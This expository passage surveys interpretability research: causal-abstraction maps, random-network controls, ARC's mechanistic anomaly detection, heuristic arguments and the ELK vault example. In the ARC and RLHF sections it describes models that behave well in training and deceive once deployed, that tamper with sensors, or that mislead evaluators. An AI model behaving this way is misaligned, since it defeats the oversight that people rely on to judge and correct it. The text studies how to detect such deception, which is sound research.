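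The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so each activation identifies its input. There are more real numbers than inputs, so the map can give each input a different number in every position of the rewritten list. The number in the position for P then identifies the whole input, which determines the value of P, and the same is true of the position for Q.

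A patch combines the number for P from one input with the remaining numbers from another. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activation not already in use. The combination also identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that some activation makes the later layers give that answer, and the map sends the combination to that activation. There are enough such activations for every combination to have its own.

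The network contributes little to this result beyond keeping the inputs distinct and being able to produce each answer. The map carries out the algorithm. The map also sets patched runs to activations that the network never reaches by itself, so this is an extreme case of the problem that Grant and colleagues studied. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting. Their theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

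### Maps learned from data

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned by repeating earlier DAS experiments, this time using small reversible neural networks as the alignment maps. In the task with two pairs, each object was a vector of four numbers, and the network under study had three layers of 16 neurons. After training, the network under study was right more than 99% of the time.

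With linear maps, the scores for the algorithm with P and Q fell substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps they were close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the network holds these variables in its early layers and then discards them. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the trained network with one with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

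For one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes everything else in one step, every kind of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A perfect map exists if the theorem's conditions hold, so Sutter and colleagues investigated the failure. They found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million. A map trained on 1,000 trials reached over 99% on those trials, but one trained on 1.28 million never exceeded 55%, even on its training data. The maps probably failed because the required lookup table was too large to learn.

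The experiments on language models used Pythia, a family of open models released with copies saved during training. The task was the one performed by the circuit in GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names, with the answer included, follow the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or ABAB. It answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. The model only had to choose between the two names, so guessing would again score about 50%.

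Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% in models of all four sizes when the weights were random. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 steps.

The untrained models do not run the algorithm under the definition of causal abstraction, because they cannot do the task without interventions. The theorem doesn't cover them either, because it assumes a network that solves the task. They can still score 100% because every trial includes a patch, through which the map can supply the answer. Reporting the model's accuracy without patches, as Sutter and colleagues do, is enough to reveal this.

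The random model's result also depends on reusing names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. A trained model already has a mechanism that works for any name, but the map for the random model may have had to learn, for each name separately, which activation would make the later layers choose it.

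A failed search is hard to interpret too. For one random model, the map's training error stopped falling for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, so someone who stopped training early would have concluded that no good map existed. Sutter and colleagues tried five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random starting points. They found no map for one of these versions, although it had learned the task, and they suspect that they had trained the map poorly.

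### Several explanations for one trained network

A researcher can rule out untrained networks by checking that the network does the task. It is harder to rule out the wrong algorithm for a network that does. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three pairs of vectors. Let a, b and c be true when the first, second and third pair match. The task is to compute

(a AND b) OR (b AND c)

which always has the same value as b AND (a OR c). One algorithm computes the two ANDs in the first expression and combines them. The other computes b and (a OR c) and combines those. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second. They then tested each network against both. These are the approximate scores from that layer onwards:

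| Network trained to use | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a AND b), (b AND c) | 100% | 75% | Almost 100% |
| b, (a OR c) | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The linear maps showed which algorithm each network had learned, but the non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two algorithms. If both ANDs are false, for instance, b could be either true or false. The non-linear map presumably recovered b from other information about the inputs that was still in the layer, whether or not the network used it.

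Multiple explanations can also arise without powerful maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

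Méloux and colleagues could list all the candidates, so an incomplete search cannot be the reason they found several explanations. Large models might have fewer explanations for each behaviour, or many more, but nobody can list all the candidates in a large model to find out. Readers of a paper that presents a single circuit for a large model should therefore ask which alternatives the researchers tried.

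### The non-linear representation dilemma

Restricting the search to linear maps blocks the construction in the theorem, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. The search will miss any variable that a network stores in another way. Without the restriction, nearly any algorithm may fit the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

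The same problem arose earlier with probes, which are classifiers that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself, so its success does not show that the network computed it. Researchers proposed remedies such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled. Interventions seemed to avoid the problem because they test what the network does with the information, but the problem returns when a trained map prepares the intervention.

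It is uncertain how much the linear restriction would miss. Some small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, use the direction of a vector to record which symbol occurred and the vector's length to record its position. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a genuinely non-linear representation, but they know of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues count the circles and helices that such models use for days of the week and for numbers as evidence of non-linear storage. The two papers disagree partly about what "non-linear" means, since a circle is curved but lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate.

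The linear maps seemed more informative in the Pythia experiments, since their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for linear storage but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear scores were also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Makelov and colleagues had likewise found a direction with a strong effect in an MLP with random weights, so linear maps can still mislead, although they are safer than non-linear ones.

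### Readable descriptions of random networks

Random networks can also pass tests that are not causal. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations in terms of features like those in the attribution graphs for Haiku. A language model, rather than a person, then writes a short description of each feature based on texts in which it is active. The description scores well if it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts.

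Heap and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to transformers with random weights and found that the features could still get good scores. Joshi and colleagues, who cite the result, point out that a good score shows only that the description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. The score does not measure what the feature does in the model.

This is possible because even a random network responds to its input. The same word always enters the network as the same vector, so a feature may be active mainly on one word or a few related ones. "Active on words for animals" could then be an accurate description, although the network has learned nothing about animals. A good score for a trained network therefore means little until someone has run the same procedure on a copy with random weights.

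### The defence of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and relate it to an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, nearly every object implements nearly every computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that even this stronger condition excludes very little unless the allowed mappings are restricted.

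Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because anyone with the map can predictably control the network's answer by setting a variable. They deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, rather than just understand a fixed set of answers from a fixed network. For example, a child who has learned to compare the relations within pairs of faces and shapes should manage when one of the pairs consists of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but still fails, the algorithm was a poor description of what she had learned.

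This is a sensible standard, but controlling a network in the theorem's sense doesn't require knowing how it normally reaches its answers. The map must already contain the algorithm's answer to every patch, so the researcher works out the answer herself and then chooses an activation that produces it. She could do the same with any network whose outputs she can set.

Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the maps, and could not learn them even with reversible networks. This matches the results for the algorithm that copies the first object. But for the other algorithms, reversible networks often learned nearly perfect maps, so the difficulty of learning a map does little to prevent false positives.

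The evidence on new inputs is mixed. In the experiment with separate names, the match survived in the trained model and disappeared in the random one, which supports the defence. But in the vector tasks, non-linear maps were scored on new random vectors and still reached over 80% on untrained networks. They also matched trained networks to the wrong algorithm. New inputs of the same kind are therefore too weak a test. A test comparable to the child's task, where the arrows are a different kind of object, would need to give the network a similarly different kind of input.

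The defence is more helpful on what it means for part of a network to represent something. According to Geiger and colleagues, the part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to get it wrong. Suppose a network answers almost every question about pairs correctly but treats two particular objects as a match when they differ. A person would say that the network made a mistake. Someone who always preferred the best-fitting algorithm would instead choose one with an exception for those two objects, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. To describe an error as an error, researchers sometimes have to prefer a simple algorithm that fits slightly less well. A map powerful enough to reach 100% makes this harder, because it can fit the errors that a person would want explained.

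### What a match assumes

A causal match is informative only if the researcher had a reason, before seeing the score, to allow some maps and exclude others. Geiger and colleagues suggest choosing maps that reflect how the system itself works. This gives some support to linear maps in transformers, because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information that is stored linearly. However, a later layer could still use a variable stored in another form. Sutter and colleagues likewise recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the variables are linear.

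The interventions must also be able to separate the candidate explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. If positive reviews in a dataset are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no experiment on those reviews can show whether a direction represents sentiment or topic. A researcher can claim only that it represents one or the other until she tests reviews that break the pattern. Similarly, when she reports a match with one algorithm, she assumes that no untested rival would match as well under the same kind of map.

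If these assumptions hold, the algorithm should help a person predict what the model will do. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in language models. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might answer incorrectly when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars, even though the currency doesn't affect the comparison. Huang and colleagues found that checking whether the model processed the new input with its existing algorithm helped predict whether it would answer correctly.

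## Explanations checked by machine and read by nobody

Huang and colleagues could check whether a model was using its usual algorithm on a new input because people had first written that algorithm down. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, wants to run a similar check with an explanation that no person has to understand. One program would find the explanation and another would use it. Paul Christiano set out the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

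### The diamond and the cameras

Suppose several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. On some inputs it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and on others because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the predicted pictures alone.

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a set of trusted inputs, on which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. A program finds an explanation of why the model predicts the diamond's picture on those inputs, then tests whether the same explanation covers the prediction on a new input. In Christiano's example, the explanation is that the cameras keep receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement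 of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm without needing a definition of theft.

This method looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, rather than for unusual inputs, as ordinary anomaly detection does. Christiano hopes it would catch a model that answers honestly in training because it predicts that it would otherwise be replaced, but gives false answers once it is in use. The same parts of the model might produce both kinds of answer, but for different reasons.

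A realistic explanation would contain many mechanisms, and nobody would have labelled the bad ones. Christiano therefore has the researchers choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the share of trusted cases due to bad mechanisms. Any selection of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour could be the complete set of good ones. The detector finds the selection that explains the new case least well, and raises an alarm if that selection explains too little. Here is an invented example:

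| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A guard stops a thief | 4.9% |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

If ε is 1%, a selection can leave out tampering but neither of the other mechanisms. The alarm then goes off when a thief tampers with the cameras, but not when a guard stops a thief. If guards accounted for only 0.5% of the trusted cases, a selection could leave them out as well, and the alarm would also go off when a guard stopped a thief.

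Christiano regards such false alarms as a serious problem, because people will want a capable system to protect the diamond in new ways. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. The camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there when a new defence works, but for a reason unrelated to the diamond when a thief tampers with both. A detector that had to explain the agreement might therefore accept the new defence and still catch the tampering. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it knows what form its explanations will take.

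### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

The strictest way to make "explanation" precise is to require a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, score an explanation of a network by how short a proof it allows and how high a minimum accuracy that proof guarantees.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step of 1, and copies what it attends to. Anyone can prove the accuracy of such a network without knowing this, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Knowing the mechanism lets the proof skip most of that work. But wherever the account leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part takes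 the most harmful value possible. (Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages.)

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyse the attention pattern, the copying and the path around the head separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

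The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. This trade-off also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the network. Some proofs assumed that the attention pattern depended only on the size of each number. At the same proof length, they guaranteed higher accuracy for networks in which this assumption was closer to the truth.

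*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal account of a mechanism, because the score rises with both accuracy and simplicity and doesn't depend on any reader's opinion. However, the score also depends on the prover's skill. Without one technique for bounding sums, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

The larger difficulty is that errors compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, they had to assume that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer, and they suggest arguing about the typical case instead of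 the worst one.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC had already been working on such arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a computation without proving the estimate, and the estimate can change when somebody points out structure the argument missed. By default, it treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, an assumption called the presumption of independence.

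For example, let A and B be the results of two fair coin flips, and suppose a network outputs 1 if "A" and "A or B" are both true. The first condition holds half the time and the second three quarters of the time. If we presume they are independent, we estimate that the network outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If we then notice that "A or B" is true whenever A is true, we revise the estimate to 0.5, which is correct.

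Such arguments are most useful for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical program that classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. But if two of the conditions always occurred together and the argument missed this, its estimate would be a million times too low, because the true probability would be 10⁻¹².

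ARC also wants its estimator not to generalise from examples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is 1. ARC wants the estimator to return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects the outputs on those inputs to the outputs on the rest. ARC wants this caution because a model that behaves well only when its input suggests it is in training could pass any number of sampled tests.

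The explanation given to the estimator could be as large as the network, and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC judges it by how well the estimator does with it, and doesn't require the estimator to verify that it is true. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network's list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. In the first version, the explanation could simply state the answer, much as an alignment map can carry out the algorithm it is supposed to find. The current version requires the estimator to give good answers, on average, to randomly chosen questions about the network.

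### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how far the organisation is from explaining a large model. It is a collection of tiny networks, some of which take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC counts a network as explained when somebody can derive its performance from its weights accurately enough.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
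|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network effectively multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and compares the results. In some regions the weights are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network fails only when the inputs are nearly equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

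To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC adds up the coincidences it contains or leaves unexplained, measured in bits. Here, checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, a set of comparisons added 4, and the near-equality of the weights added 22, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights, and ARC thinks 40 plausibly meets this standard.

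The researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network do. One, for instance, holds approximately the largest positive number so far, excluding the latest. The researchers also extended the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which was right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. Most interpretability researchers would probably count this as real insight. ARC calls the explanation incomplete, because most of the other neurons are too densely connected to analyse in this way and nobody could turn the partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given in August, Hilton (2026) still described such estimates as surprisingly hard to achieve.

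The approach works for wide networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that tracks an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer and never runs the network on an input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed fewer than a hundredth as many operations. It was often slower in practice because nobody had optimised the code. The method does not yet apply to trained networks, because it ignores some correlations that training can make important and that probably contain most of what a network has learned.

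### Anomaly detection in "quirky" language models

Nobody can yet produce heuristic arguments for a language model, so experiments on anomaly detection use cruder substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, measured how far a model's internal state on a new prompt was from its states on trusted prompts. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The trusted prompts were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test prompts were hard questions with new names of both kinds.

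The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-like prompt as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over many detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On addition, the best detectors separated the prompts perfectly in both models. On the populations task, Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, but the detectors did not pick up the difference. The correct answers on that task were distributed very differently in the easy and hard questions, which complicates the result. No detector worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

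Even the good scores may partly reflect unusual inputs rather than unusual reasons for outputs. In an earlier version of the dataset, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob". Using more names made detection harder on many tasks, which suggests that the detectors had been reacting to an unfamiliar name. Some detectors used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head affected the answer. That seems closer to detecting a reason, but these detectors did worse overall than those that only looked at activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the project, also found that no mechanistic method consistently beat the simpler ones.

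### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Anomaly detection checks whether one model produces an output in the same way on two inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models do a task in the same way, without requiring anyone to describe how they do it.

They start by altering components outside each model's circuit, which gives variants that should share its mechanism. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same model than to those of the other model. Each round makes this comparison once from each side. If s is the number of times the variants of the same model are closer, and n is the number of rounds, then

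score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If variants of the same model are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, s/n is 1 and the score is 1, because the activations provide no evidence that the two models work differently.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, pairs from the same model family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, whereas pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

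The test still depends on interpretability research, because researchers have to find the circuit before they can alter the components outside it. If the circuit is incomplete, as the one in GPT-2 small was, some variants may not share the original mechanism. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one into the other, so the result also depends on the assumption about linear storage that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

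### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to ARC's programme is that it has no method for large models. Christiano grants this in *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back as executive director. For example, nobody can work out from the weights of a current language model how often it will solve simple maths problems. He is betting that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all the surprising regularities they have found. He is also betting that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If so, gradient descent could build up the explanation during training.

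He gives the second bet a less than 50% chance of succeeding, and ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. ARC has done little recent work on defining good behaviour by its causes, because he expects finding explanations to be the harder step. The 432-parameter network is some evidence against the second bet, since training found its weights and a team of researchers could not explain them. But those researchers worked largely by hand, and the bet is about automated search.

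Another objection is that the method still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to choose the trusted inputs and know that the diamond really was in the vault. Christiano's method tolerates bad cases if their share is smaller than ε, but it does not help when people cannot tell good cases from bad ones at all.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a different explanation. Suppose the diamond normally stays in view for a billion equally common reasons, all harmless, and ε is one in a billion. ARC notes that the detector then cannot distinguish any one of these reasons from tampering. If researchers could divide an explanation however they liked, the detector would give the same verdict on every input. The alignment maps of the previous case raised the same difficulty, and ARC has yet to say which divisions to allow. A related question is which facts to leave unexplained,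 such as the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* expresses a hope that a suitable training objective would settle this automatically, as ordinary training already does for the model.

An alarm also shows only that the usual explanation fails, not what has gone wrong, and that explanation may be as hard to read as the network. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input, or examining such inputs more closely. He concedes that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, and that in others nobody may be able to judge the flagged behaviour.

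## Explanations trained on human approval

ARC hopes to let a program search for explanations without asking anyone's opinion, since nobody has to read the result. A developer who does want people to read the explanations has to tell the search something about people. The obvious way is to train a model to describe what happens inside a network, have people rate the descriptions, and reward the ones they find easy to follow. A short argument predicts that this will fail in the same way as RLHF:

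1. Whether an explanation is understandable depends on the people who read it.
2. A search for understandable explanations therefore needs a signal from people.
3. People can tell whether an explanation reads well, but not whether it is true of the network.
4. The search will therefore select explanations that convince people, whether or not they are true.

There is some evidence that understanding depends on the reader. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees, although researchers often assume that shorter ones are easier to understand. They conclude that making models interpretable to people "will always require user studies". *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025) also counts an explanation as good only if its reader can understand it, and argues that mechanistic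 interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness instead. Some researchers who worked on RLHF for safety reasons said one motive was that training models to be interpretable, like several other alignment strategies, tends to build on human feedback, so human feedback has to work well first.

Training on human approval could reward false explanations. Suppose raters compare two explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59: the model's claim that it carried the 1, and the researchers' account of two parallel paths. Most raters would presumably prefer the familiar explanation, and a reward model fitted to their choices would teach the explainer to describe carrying, which is false. This would be worse than feedback from raters with no preference, which would favour neither explanation.

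### The vault and the reporter

The diamond in the vault comes from an earlier ARC report on this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system that controls the vault's defences. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that receives the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to them. Many of these sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can score as well as one that stops a thief.

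The predictor must somehow take the picture into account to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, so they add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, where any tampering is obvious, and consider whether it will also answer honestly when people cannot tell what happened.

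To analyse this, they assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables together with the ways they depend on one another. Anyone who knows some of the variables can use the net to work out probabilities for the rest. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two very different reporters could then pass the training:

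- The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. To find the diamond, it goes through the points in space until it reaches the one that contains the diamond.
- The human simulator takes only the videos and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Scene | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
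| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it and the video shows this | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and no viewer could tell | No | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss, and training on those answers does not favour the honest one. If the people who label the scenes make any mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

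One proposed fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will check those and conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this viewer will give the wrong answer, while the direct translator will give the right one.

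The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. It also answers correctly on the operator's scenes. But if the system later finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that nobody knows, this reporter will still answer that the diamond is safe, so better labels only move the failure to harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to use the predictor's internals to rule out the human simulator. The predictor computes the predicted video last, and the direct translator needs only earlier results, such as the diamond's position. A developer could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late activations. But suppose a robber rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can already determine that people will believe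 the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can answer early and avoid the penalty.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case because they want a method that will still work for systems much more capable than people. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, although 32 proposals won prizes for getting past the counterexamples already published.

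### A reporter that reasons for itself

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that the reporter called a "human simulator" fails because it works out the answers for itself from the predictor's input instead of reading them from the predictor. The name suggests a system that tries to please people, which the post argues is a misunderstanding.

The post describes a hypothetical model trained directly on questions that people can answer, with no mistakes in the answers. The model might well learn to look for the right answer rather than guess what people think, since guessing adds a step. But it would still fail on questions far beyond human ability, because it was never trained to answer them. The predictor is supposed to supply the missing ability, since it learned from sensor data rather than human labels. But if the predictor is large and uses unfamiliar concepts,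 reading it may be more complicated than reasoning from scratch, and training may produce a reporter that ignores the predictor and calls the diamond safe without knowing that it is not.

This view seems right when the labels contain no mistakes, and it weakens the comparison with RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, raters reward errors they don't notice, so better raters would help. In the vault example, training can fail even if the raters never make a mistake, because two reporters fit their answers equally well. Both problems can occur together, and the post acknowledges that human bias in the labels makes a model more likely to learn to predict what people think.

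To keep the reporter from ignoring the predictor, a developer could reward answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. If two worlds produce the same video but only one contains the diamond, the direct translator gives different answers and the human simulator gives the same one. But ARC points out that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without reporting anything about it.

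ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* connects the problem to interpretability. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a face, and a single neuron represents its estimate of whether a person is there. Anyone who found the neuron could use it to tell a real person from a tampered camera, and to explain specifically why the model predicted a face. ARC doesn't expect a single neuron to play this role, but it thinks both tasks require finding the same representation, however complicated it is. If so, ratings of the reporter's answers can't replace finding that representation.

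### Early experiments with people

Lage and colleagues had already put people into the search for an interpretable model. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M)

where p(X | M) is high if the model is accurate enough on the data X, and p(M) measures how easy the model is to use. To estimate p(M), they asked people to predict the model's output and timed them:

ease = longest time allowed − average response time

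They trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets, one about whether mushrooms are edible and one about people's incomes, and kept the trees that were accurate enough. Machine learning researchers then answered questions about one tree at a time. After each quiz, a statistical model used the response times so far to choose a promising tree to test next.

Response times fell over ten rounds. Practice did not seem to explain this, because a person who took the same quiz ten times sped up by only about two seconds. The search found a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features on the income data, so no single formula for simplicity would have picked both. An earlier attempt with paid online workers had failed because their response times varied too much.

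This is good evidence that people can guide a search towards readable models. But a decision tree is its own explanation, so a search among trees cannot produce a false explanation. For neural networks, Lage and colleagues proposed showing people a small tree fitted to the network's behaviour around one input, which had to agree with the network on at least 90% of sampled nearby inputs. This automatic check, rather than the response times, would have kept the explanation true. They tested this version only in simulations, without people.

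Later experiments examined what happens when the text itself may be wrong. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a language model with RLHF on question answering and programming, two tasks with known right answers. They recruited skilled evaluators and measured how often the model was right, how often the evaluators judged it right, and how often the evaluators were mistaken. They also measured the false positive rate, which is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In an invented example with 40 such questions, if evaluators accepted 16 of the original model's answers and 24 of the trained model's, the false positive rate would rise from 40% to 60%.

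Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made evaluators more prone to error. Evaluators with limited time or competence came to believe that the model performed better than it did, as Lang and Forré (2025) summarise the result in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Wen and colleagues could measure this only because they had an answer key, which nobody has for a written account of a large network's internals.

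*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. A "helpful" model learned to convince a smaller verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" model learned to convince it with subtly wrong ones. The verifier trained on both kinds and, over several rounds, became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, even in a sample where half of them were wrong. The sneaky model's errors became more concentrated in one place in the solution, and people with little time found them harder to spot.

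Both models were rewarded for convincing the verifier. The only difference was that the answer key was used to reward the helpful model for correct answers and the sneaky model for incorrect ones. A developer who rewards explanations for being convincing, and has no way to check them, cannot tell which kind of model she is training.

### Preference training since 2025

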